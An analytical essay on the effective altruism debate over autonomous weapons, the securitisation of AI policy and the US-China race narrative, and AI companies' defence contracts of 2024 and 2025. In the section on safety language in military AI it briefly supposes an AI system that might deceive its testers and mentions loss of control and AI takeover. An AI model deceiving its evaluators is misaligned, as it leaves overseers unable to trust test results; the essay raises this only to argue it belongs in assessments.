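Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had the impression that parts of effective altruism doubted that autonomous weapons were an important issue. He replied in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), arguing mostly on the sceptics' own terms.

Aguirre thinks a treaty on autonomous weapons would be practice for governing AGI. Countries are tempted to race for both technologies, the governments involved are secretive, and the systems may behave in ways nobody predicted. International bodies that work on AI often leave out military issues because those questions are contentious, so diplomats get no practice at the hardest part. Autonomous weapons are unpopular with the public and AI researchers, so Aguirre considers them the easiest area for military powers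 to learn to cooperate in.

Kyle Bogosian, a sceptic who writes as kbog, wasn't sure whether the landmine treaty offered many lessons for AGI. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison. Most countries have given up germ weapons, which is encouraging, but the convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. If a country secretly broke a similar treaty on AGI by building one that couldn't be controlled, the world might not survive.

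Aguirre also classes some autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction, because one person could use them to kill many people without an army. He supposes a tiny armed drone might cost $100. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. Bogosian objects that drones this cheap fly only about 100 metres, that most people are indoors at any given time, and that defences would improve too.

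Even if Aguirre's price is right, mass killing would fall far short of extinction. At $400 each, killing all 8 billion people would cost $3.2 trillion, assuming nobody hid or fought back. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* lists conditions under which drone swarms could become a global catastrophic risk, including a delay in AGI, drones that cost less than a dollar, and defences that lag behind. It concludes that swarms alone are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

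His argument about escalation could change the ranking much more. He cites estimates that put the chance of nuclear war between major powers at 0.5% to 20% over the next few decades, and he thinks such a war would probably kill between 1 and 7 billion people in its first year. If autonomous weapons increased the chance by a tenth of its current level, the expected death toll would be between 500,000 and 150 million.

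Bogosian countered that robots would also save soldiers. About 87,000 people a year were dying in wars involving states, so if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. He accepted that a 10% rise in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh this, but he thought 10% was too pessimistic.

He may be right about that, but a much smaller rise would be enough. If there is a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill 4 billion people, the expected toll is 400 million. Raising that risk by one part in 600 would cancel out the 650,000 lives saved, and raising it by one part in 100 would add 4 million expected deaths. In the worked example, $1 million spent on addressing autonomous weapons would then save 4,900 lives instead of 900, provided the money reduced the nuclear danger as effectively as it reduced the direct harm.

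The weak point is that nobody knows whether autonomous weapons would make nuclear war more likely. They may turn a misunderstanding into a battle before anyone can intervene. But Bogosian points out that a government can accept compensation for a destroyed robot, whereas soldiers' deaths create pressure for revenge.

### Bogosian's case against campaigning for a ban

After Elon Musk and other company founders wrote to the CCW in 2017, Bogosian urged effective altruists not to work on stopping autonomous weapons. In *On AI weapons* (2019), a long review of the arguments, he concluded that the weapons were more likely to do good than harm, although he was quite uncertain.

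Much of Bogosian's case concerns who dies in wars. Critics fear that governments will fight more often if they don't have to risk their own soldiers. Bogosian found that in recent wars between organised armies, civilians made up between 0.3% of the dead, in the Falklands, and around 80%, in Kosovo. If civilians typically make up 50% of the dead, replacing every soldier with a machine would halve the deaths in each war, so the number of wars would have to more than double before total deaths rose. If they make up 75%, the number of wars would have to rise by more than a third. He thinks either increase is unlikely.

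That calculation assumes that both sides automate. By Bogosian's figures, about 4,800 coalition troops, 35,000 Iraqi combatants and 100,000 civilians died in the Iraq War. Replacing only the coalition's troops with robots would have prevented about 3% of those deaths, and less than 4% more wars of this kind would have cancelled out that benefit. WILPF worries about exactly this kind of war, in which a rich country attacks a poor one. Bogosian recognises that the fear makes more sense for such wars, but he argues that long Western operations to stabilise a country do good at least half the time, which is a much more contentious claim than his arithmetic.

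He also worries that the campaign will weaken democracies, because activists can shame engineers in California far more easily than in Beijing or Moscow. If they turn Western researchers against military work without getting a treaty, China may also have less reason to negotiate. He therefore advises opponents of autonomous weapons to work directly for an international agreement instead of stirring up general hostility to the weapons.

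This is partly right, since employee protests did lead Google to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. But the effect doesn't seem to have lasted. Google has since dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and the Pentagon has asked for billions of dollars for autonomous systems. These facts make it hard to argue that campaigners have disarmed the United States, and they also discourage anyone who hopes that stigma will restrain it.

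Like Bogosian, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Aguirre's essay was sceptical, and thought it plausible that every law in this area would be a bad idea, because people have often overestimated what regulation can achieve. That is a reason to examine a particular treaty closely, but it doesn't show that a ban on weapons that target people would do harm.

Bogosian's most useful suggestion may be to worry about who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle. Like Amodei, he fears that machines would obey orders that soldiers might refuse, citing soldiers who broke with their governments during the revolutions in Sudan and Armenia. He would support a rule that autonomous weapons must refuse to target their own country's people, but a government able to update the software could remove the rule.

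### What a disarmament campaigner could reply

A disarmament campaigner could object that effective altruists are neglecting people whom armies are killing now in favour of a disaster that may never happen. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that the danger from autonomous weapons requires fewer assumptions about future technology than the danger from superintelligence.

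Effective altruists can reply that AGI would also endanger people alive today, and that they already account for uncertainty by weighting outcomes by their probability. AGI also looks less remote than it did. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems*, 80,000 Hours reports that the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from 50 years away to five between 2020 and the time of writing. A ban on autonomous weapons also wouldn't save everyone they would otherwise kill, because an army without them might kill many of the same people with piloted drones.

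Still, the objection has some merit. Researchers can count the dead in a war and look for changes after a treaty, as they have done with landmines, but nobody can observe whether a grant cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.99%. A donor who distrusts such estimates could reasonably prefer the weapons campaign. 80,000 Hours says its openness to very uncertain projects is among the most controversial reasons for its ranking.

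The campaigner could also say that some acts are wrong regardless of how many lives they save or cost. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) agreed that people should never let a machine decide to kill someone. An absolute rule like this does not fit naturally into a calculation that adds up lives. Bogosian rejects the appeal to dignity outright because he thinks it puts an abstract principle ahead of people's actual welfare.

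Ranking autonomous weapons below AGI as a cause doesn't imply that armies may use them. A donor to AGI safety can support a ban on autonomous weapons, just as someone who gives money to malaria research can think torture is always wrong. The ranking conflicts with disarmament when someone uses the totals behind it to argue that the weapons are acceptable, as Bogosian does.

Finally, a campaigner could argue that a ban would create norms that help with later AI. The formula can include this, because 80,000 Hours says that importance should ideally cover the effects of progress on other problems. In the worked example, if a weapons treaty reduced the chance of extinction from AGI from 1% to 0.99%, it would prevent 800,000 expected deaths, almost as many as the 900,000 the weapons were expected to cause directly. Such a small reduction in risk is easy to leave out of the calculation, but including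 it could nearly double the treaty's value.

The claim is also easy to invent, because supporters of almost any cause could say their work has a similar effect on extinction risk. A failed negotiation might also do harm if governments learned from it that great powers can block limits on AI without consequences. The claim would be more convincing if campaigners could point to something specific that carries over to AGI, such as a way to inspect military software or a group of Chinese and American officials who have learned to negotiate about it.

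### Has the ranking moved since 2025?

The main organisations have given more attention to military AI since 2025, but there is little sign that autonomous weapons have moved up their priority lists. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on the arrival of AGI. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (June 2025) merged nuclear weapons into great-power conflict and added AI-enabled power grabs near the top. EA Funds, a grantmaker within the movement, has also decided to close its Long-Term Future Fund and start a Transformative AI Fund, which will focus mainly on technical safety and governance.

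In October 2025, Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Paul Scharre for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Scharre, who considers a total ban unrealistic, warned of "flash wars" that automated forces might escalate too fast for people to stop. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses Ukraine's efforts to build fully autonomous forces. But the top post by relevance on the forum's topic page *Autonomous weapon*, by Pablo, Clarke and colleagues, was still *On AI weapons*, which was then six years old.

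The new entry on power grabs may give disarmament campaigners their best chance of moving autonomous weapons up the list. 80,000 Hours includes militaries among the groups that could use AI to take and keep extraordinary power, and says work on this problem might be even more valuable than work on AI takeover because so few people do it. A law requiring a person to decide each use of force would keep someone in place who could refuse an unlawful order. But a treaty under the CCW would be poorly suited to this purpose, because the convention applies to armed conflicts and not to riots or other internal disturbances.

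## What happens when AI safety is argued as a matter of national security?

Officials in Washington usually rank national security near the top of their concerns about AI. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. People in AI safety have used security arguments to ask for chip controls and tests of dangerous models, and AI companies have used very similar arguments to oppose safety laws.

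### How an issue becomes a security threat

Scholars of international relations call this process securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They argued that no issue belongs to national security by nature. People put it there, in five steps:

1. A speaker with authority, such as a president or a general, raises the issue.
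2. The speaker names something that needs protection, which the theory calls the "referent object". It is often the state, but it can be a culture or an ecosystem.
3. The speaker claims that its survival is at stake and that time is running out.
4. An audience, such as a parliament or the public, accepts the claim.
5. The government takes exceptional measures that people would not normally tolerate.

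E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter, applies these steps to the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015. President François Hollande declared that France was at war, then ordered border controls and a state of emergency. If the French had rejected that description, his speech would have been only a "securitising move", the theory's term for an attempt that may fail.

Under the theory, a securitised threat can still be real. The attackers killed 130 people, but Hollande could have called the killings a crime. Calling them a war made different responses possible. Likewise, showing that somebody has securitised AI doesn't show that AI is harmless, though critics sometimes write as if it did. Wæver still preferred "desecuritisation", a return to ordinary politics, because emergencies give leaders powers that few people can check.

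AGI may be especially easy to securitise. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people put up little resistance to claims about an abstract threat when they have no direct experience that contradicts them. This equally helps those who warn about Chinese superintelligence and those who warn about human extinction.

### Four attempts to securitise AI

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, with Eric Schmidt as chairman and 15 members from technology, business, universities and the security services. NSCAI published its final report in March 2021. Its *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that its room for manoeuvre was shrinking. The *Final Report Executive Summary* rejected small budget increases and called for leadership from the White House. These arguments closely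 match the pattern the theory describes, including the warning that time to act is running out.

The table compares it with three later attempts.

| Speaker | What needs protection | Danger | Proposed measure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | American security and technological leadership | Losing to China | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, tighter controls on chipmaking tools | Washington adopted much of it |
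| Supporters of a halt to state AI laws, 2025 | The US lead in AI | Rules that let China catch up | No state regulation for ten years | The House agreed, the Senate refused |
| UK government, 2025 | National security and the public | AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and crime | An AI Security Institute | The government renamed its existing institute |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Humanity | Loss of control | A prohibition on superintelligence | Neither the US nor China has agreed |

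The arguments in the first and last rows have the same structure but differ in their referent object, the thing to be protected. AI safety began with a danger to everyone, for which the obvious remedy is to slow down or cooperate. Once the referent object is the United States and the danger is China, the obvious remedies are to speed up or to hold China back. Humanitarian disarmament advocates start from a third referent object, the person a weapon might kill, so they see little value in either country having a lead.

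CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) welcomed the commission's report on the day it appeared, calling it the "opening salvo" of a national technology strategy. The defence contractor Booz Allen also endorsed the message, but this is weaker evidence of persuasion because contractors would earn money from the proposals. The chip rules of October 2022 are better evidence. Parts of them took effect on the day they were published, before the public could comment, though this was less unusual than it looks because American law exempts export controls from the usual consultation.

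A security argument can fail to persuade its audience, as the proposed halt to state AI laws shows. The House passed the halt in May 2025, after supporters had argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China win, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He used executive power to pursue part of what Congress had declined to enact, which is the kind of shortcut that worries securitisation theorists.

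American policy as a whole still looks only partly securitised. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measures which words appear close together in official American, European and Chinese documents on AI from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, "risk" had the most connections, "safety" was most closely associated with "robustness" and "reliability", and the most influential words included "education", "employment" and "finance". These are the words of routine management, but the sample consists of governance documents such as Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and race talk is more common in speeches and lobbying.

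### The renamed institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

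The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI Now, a New York research group critical of the AI industry, saw the partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' weaknesses could themselves endanger national security. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the institute's new name together with an agreement with Anthropic meant to help the economy grow. The agreement gave the institute's parent department an interest in the success of a company whose models the institute tests.

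The United States followed in June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he told the centre to focus on national security, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and foreign AI. The centre later ran the test mentioned earlier, in which a DeepSeek model complied with far more malicious requests than American models did.

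Neither change ended safety research. The British institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, and the American one still tests models for dangerous capabilities. Concern about bias lost priority because it's hard to present bias as a threat from an enemy. The choice between "safety" and "security" matters less in Chinese, where *anquan* means both. In the Chinese documents Guo and Zhang studied, the word was most closely associated with "stability".

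### Who promoted the race story?

*When the Chips Are Down*, a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, traces the AI race narrative from 2017 to 2025. One of the four wrote Transformer's article on the subject, which draws heavily on the paper, and another edits Transformer. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds the journalism centre where the article's author works. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it supported CSET and RAND, which the article says helped shape Biden's China policy. The article discloses the grants, but readers might reasonably check whether it is too lenient towards CSET and RAND.

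By this account, the story took hold after China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Booz Allen and a Washington think tank sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* comparing the contest to the space race. Also in 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

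Large technology companies soon found a second use for the argument that America must keep up with China. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal at Facebook, he warned that restricting facial recognition could leave America behind China. Two years earlier he had been courting Beijing and went for a well-publicised jog around Tiananmen Square. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI later told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

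After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, officials began to worry that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a "decisive strategic advantage". The phrase comes from AI safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which he wrote largely as a warning about losing control of AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a similar shift, from an early concern about anyone misusing advanced AI to a concern about China in particular. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) also attributes much of the "AI cold war" framing to securitisation.

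The Trump administration kept talking about a race but changed the policy. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant a world running on American technology. Nvidia could then argue that America would win by selling chips abroad, whereas Biden's officials had thought it would win by withholding them. Since the goal of winning the race can be used to support either policy, it doesn't help in choosing between them.

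### How the race became an argument against safety laws

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the AI race with China and argued against state AI laws.

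Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He said he did so because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, so the veto doesn't prove that the argument about a race with China worked. That argument was one of several against regulation, and it didn't stop Newsom from signing SB 53, a milder law, a year later.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning that a country should give up safety rules to win the race and tidy up afterwards. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, finds it in submissions to the Trump administration in March 2025. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030 and that state rules could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Abiri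 argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

- Extra speed produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow companies down a lot.
- The lead adds more to security than the missing rules take away.

Abiri disputes the first assumption by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a company gains three months by skipping tests and its rivals catch up in three months, the benefit is small. An advocate of racing could answer that three months might be decisive if AI suddenly began to improve itself, and that Abiri's figures come from a period when it hadn't. Against the second assumption, he claims that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". That is too strong, since both carmakers also had substantial government funding, but the low cost of testing supports him. Whether the third assumption holds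 depends on the danger. Screening orders of synthetic DNA, for example, would make a bioweapon harder to build whichever country's model had supplied the instructions.

Security arguments can also support regulation, as they did with the chip controls and the June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models. Rules aimed at a foreign threat seem to survive more easily than rules that protect Americans from American companies.

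Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing, though he warns that the evidence there is circumstantial. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to seize the high ground in core AI technologies. In 2023 China dropped a plan to require licences for all generative AI services but kept its strict content rules. This evidence fits poorly with Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the race story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But his claim is about a race to superintelligence, while Xi was talking about AI in general.

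### Safety language in military AI

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of AI Now think the AI safety community has damaged the meaning of safety. Their 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compares the community's methods with those of engineers who work on nuclear plants and aircraft. Those engineers start with a risk threshold, the level of danger above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts should estimate risks and a democratic society should decide which ones to accept.

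Engineers then build systems to meet the threshold. One common scale has four levels, based on how often a safeguard fails when somebody needs it. At the lowest level it fails between 1% and 10% of the time, and at the highest no more than 0.01%. Suppose an army had an automatic check that blocked strikes on hospitals, and needed it 1,000 times a month. The check would fail 10 to 100 times a month at the lowest level, and at most about once every ten months at the highest.

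AI companies have adopted the vocabulary of safety testing without its numerical standards. A "safety case" is traditionally a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that companies apply the term to general claims, such as that a model won't try to undermine its developer's safeguards, and set no acceptable failure rate. "Red-teaming" in AI usually means prompting a model until it produces something harmful, whereas the term once meant staging an attack to see whether an organisation could detect it and respond. A military buyer familiar with these terms may think a chatbot has passed tests that nobody has run.

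They also say this looser meaning makes safety easy to dismiss. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that reliable power plants would win the AI future and "hand-wringing about safety" would not, although engineers make power plants reliable largely through safety work.

The criticism of the vocabulary is convincing, especially for weapons and targeting systems. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they describe "AI safety" proponents as working to speed up military adoption. That description fits some companies but not the people in AI safety who reject racing, and the paper rarely separates the two. It also treats loss of control as speculation. Nobody can give a reliable failure rate for a system that might deceive its testers, but the assessment should still include that danger, and an army would need to test for it as well as for ordinary failures.

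AI Now also worries that the people who set the thresholds will profit from low ones, and that military and commercial secrecy will keep outsiders from checking. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay adds defence contractors and the officials who buy from them to the list of people with an interest in the race. He also put the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero. That forecast looks much less reliable a year later, but his point about incentives doesn't depend on it.

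### The charge against effective altruists

In February 2024 the socialist magazine Jacobin accused effective altruists of pushing the Biden administration towards confrontation with China. Its article *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* says the chip export controls of October 2022 gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. As evidence, it cites CSET's links to Open Philanthropy and the White House, and CSET alumni's public arguments for such controls. Transformer adds that Jason Matheny, CSET's founder, also served on the NSCAI, and that Open Philanthropy funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

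These links show access and influence, but not that CSET directed the policy, which also had support from Schmidt's commission and from officials who had been restricting Huawei since 2019. Jacobin acknowledges that the case is an inference by using the words "every indication".

CSET also spent some of Open Philanthropy's money on countering fears of China. In 2019 its researchers estimated that the Chinese government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research the previous year, not the tens of billions some Americans had claimed. In June 2023 Helen Toner, who worked at CSET and sat on OpenAI's board, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding that Chinese language models were well behind and that regulation would not make America lose the race. The first claim is now badly out of date. Still, both pieces suggest that CSET did not only want to frighten Washington.

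Defenders of the national security framing can also argue that officials listen to security arguments when they ignore ethical ones. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's officials talked about misinformation and lost jobs, but said bluntly in private that keeping China from winning came first. A safety advocate who wanted those officials to test whether models could help people make bioweapons had good reason to mention national security. In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a Senate hearing that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two or three years, and he asked for mandatory testing. He also said that a pause would hand power to adversaries. Opponents of regulation could quote his argument against a pause without accepting his argument for testing.

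### Did safety advocates create the race story?

Contractors, technology companies and the Pentagon were telling the general story of an AI race with China by 2019, before AI safety had much influence in Washington. Safety advocates did not create that story, and it would probably have continued without their help.

People known for worrying about AI bear more responsibility for the AGI version of the arms-race story than for the older one. Bostrom supplied the idea of a decisive advantage, and Aschenbrenner and Amodei applied it to China in essays that people in Washington read. Altman's 2017 warning counts too, since OpenAI then presented itself as a nonprofit that would build AGI safely. Together they gave the race an endpoint and a reason to believe that coming second would be fatal. Their reputation for worrying about AI also made them more credible than a contractor selling drones.

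Race talk then made things harder for others in the same community. The sponsors of SB 1047 had to answer the claim that their bill would help China, and people who wanted talks with Beijing had to contend with the suspicion that race talk had created. Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published a plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

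The roles also overlap. In January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later he co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues against a bid for dominance. His co-author Dan Hendrycks runs the organisation whose political arm sponsored SB 1047.

### What can anyone know about their motives?

Contracts, grants and job histories show who stood to gain, but a person can profit from a belief and still hold it sincerely. Aschenbrenner's investment fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and would profit if his essay is right. He may have written the essay to attract investors, or he may have started the fund because he believed what he wrote.

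Changes of position are more informative about motives. Zuckerberg went from courting Beijing to warning about it just as senators threatened to regulate Facebook, which looks opportunistic. Private statements also help. The officials who spoke to Axios were, if anything, more worried about China in private than in public. This suggests they meant it, although they knew they were talking to reporters.

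Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. It supports chip controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors, which fits both self-interest and a real fear of Chinese AGI. It also supports some domestic safety rules that cost it money, which makes pure self-interest less likely. The most revealing evidence would be what its executives say to each other about China in private, which outsiders don't have.

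## How did each side react to AI companies' defence contracts of 2024 and 2025?

Many people in AI safety judged the defence contracts of 2024 and 2025 by the safeguards that came with them, while disarmament and human-rights groups more often objected to companies supplying the military at all. Neither side was united. Some of the sharpest criticism of Anthropic appeared on an effective altruist forum, and some of the groups that wanted companies to end their support for targeting systems would have accepted safeguards on other military software.

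### What the companies changed in 2024

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then rewrote the policy without announcing it, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed. The new policy still forbade customers to develop or use weapons or to injure people, but it dropped the general ban on military work. Robson (2024), in *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools*, adds that communications surveillance also remained banned. OpenAI said it wanted to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By October, OpenAI (2024) was also considering work on logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm, and promised to review each project internally.

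Anthropic announced its own exceptions in June 2024 in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. They let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military action. Anthropic kept its bans on designing or using weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions covered only models that Anthropic considered too weak to need its stricter precautions against catastrophe.

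On 7 November 2024 Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the data company Palantir announced they would offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies, according to TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024). Claude would run inside Palantir's software on a system cleared for data up to "secret", one level below top secret.

Meta had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors three days earlier. Clegg (2024) wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Oracle, for example, was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Scale AI was adapting it for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", which is much closer to combat. Meta still forbade everyone else from using Llama for military, nuclear or espionage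 purposes, though NDTV reports that it made the same exception for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

Meta had little power to enforce that rule, because anyone can download Llama and run it privately. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an older Llama model.

OpenAI's partnership with the weapons maker Anduril, announced on 4 December, came closest to combat use. The companies planned to train models on Anduril's records of drone attacks so that soldiers could detect and respond to incoming drones faster. The press release, reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), describes the models as a way to combine urgent data and reduce the burden on human operators. OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited using its technology to "harm people, destroy property,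 or develop weapons". Shooting down a drone destroys property, so OpenAI must have interpreted the rule as allowing defensive uses.

### Google's pledge and the Pentagon awards of 2025

In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 it deleted that promise along with the rest of its list of applications it would not pursue. Google's new principles included commitments to human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but no longer ruled out any particular military use. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, co-wrote the announcement.

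In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI had received its award in June, to develop prototypes for what the Pentagon called "both warfighting and enterprise domains" (quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract*). "Enterprise" here means office work, and Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* gives purchasing and health care as examples.

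Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes, some of them trained further on Pentagon data, and to help the Pentagon anticipate how adversaries might use AI. The company said it had strict usage policies but didn't list what they would forbid under this agreement. The Pentagon disclosed even less. *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials revealed very little beyond the general purpose of the four awards and later cited national security as the reason. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether the contracts kept the companies' public rules.

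The amounts were small for both buyer and sellers. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million of OpenAI's $200 million when it made the award. Anthropic's full $200 million would come to $100 million a year, roughly 2.5% of its annualised revenue of about $4 billion in mid-2025. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, finds that much of the Pentagon's spending on AI has gone to Palantir and Anduril. The 2025 awards therefore look more like a way into the defence market than a source of quick profit. The companies were also building personal ties. OpenAI had put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, on its board, and executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir joined the Army Reserve as officers in June 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future*.

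### The companies' reasons

The companies mostly said they were defending democracy. OpenAI wrote that "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development", and Google used almost the same words when it dropped its pledge. Anthropic wanted democracies to keep their technological lead "to protect against authoritarian misuse". Clegg warned that China was racing to develop open models, and wanted the world to build on American ones. The Anduril press release went furthest, calling the race with China "a pivotal moment" in which America might lose its military edge.

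This argument uses Amodei's entente strategy to justify taking defence contracts. It explains why an American company might want the American military to have good AI. It is much less useful for deciding which uses to allow, since an army can defend a democracy with maintenance software, intelligence reports or autonomous weapons that target people.

OpenAI also hoped to influence how governments use AI by helping to set norms for national security work "with transparency and care". A supplier may well have more say than a protester, but a company can't easily be transparent about work its customer keeps secret.

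Some defended the contracts by arguing that somebody else would do the work anyway. OpenAI's executives told staff that authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*. They were probably right, but this shows only that the United States might need a supplier, not that it had to be OpenAI. The history of Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme, is better evidence that another company would have stepped in. When Google left Maven after its employees protested, the general in charge gave the work to Palantir, as Klare recounts. Maven later grew into a system that gives American commanders detailed information on possible targets across the Middle East.

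The hope that a company can influence the Pentagon is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company is replaceable. The Pentagon has little reason to accept conditions from a supplier it can easily replace, and if it can't easily replace the company, the company's refusal would make a difference.

In September 2025 Semafor reported that law enforcement agencies were frustrated because Anthropic would not let them use Claude for some kinds of surveillance. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* relays the report and describes the Trump administration's annoyance. Claude was then the only leading model cleared for some top-secret work, so officials couldn't easily switch to a competitor. Anthropic's rules therefore had some effect in 2025, but its leverage would shrink once its competitors were cleared as well.

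### Safety researchers and forums

Anthropic's deal with Palantir set off an argument among safety researchers online. One Anthropic researcher defended it, saying that the company had been open with its staff and that intelligence analysis was clearly acceptable. The researcher argued that anyone worried about catastrophe had to work with the US government, and that trying to keep AI away from it would fail. The researcher also feared that AI safety would lose its focus if it took on every way a government might misuse a model.

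Even some of Anthropic's usual critics agreed. One thought military technology accounted for very little of the danger from AI, but worried that defence work would make it harder for the government and the public to hold Anthropic to account. Another participant believed some autonomous weapons would make coups and loss of control easier, but suspected that Anthropic's ban on weapons work was too strict.

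Others disagreed strongly. One argued that a model trained to help kill people is more likely to turn out dangerous, unless somebody can show otherwise. Several doubted that Anthropic could enforce its terms, since American intelligence agencies had broken surveillance laws before. They wanted the company to publish every exception it granted and to have some of its staff check how agencies were using Claude.

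Those were reasonable requests. Another Anthropic employee confirmed that the terms from June still applied to Palantir, but Anthropic had given intelligence analysis only as an example of an exception, so readers couldn't tell whether there were others. Anthropic's terms also let it adjust restrictions to an agency's "mission and legal authorities".

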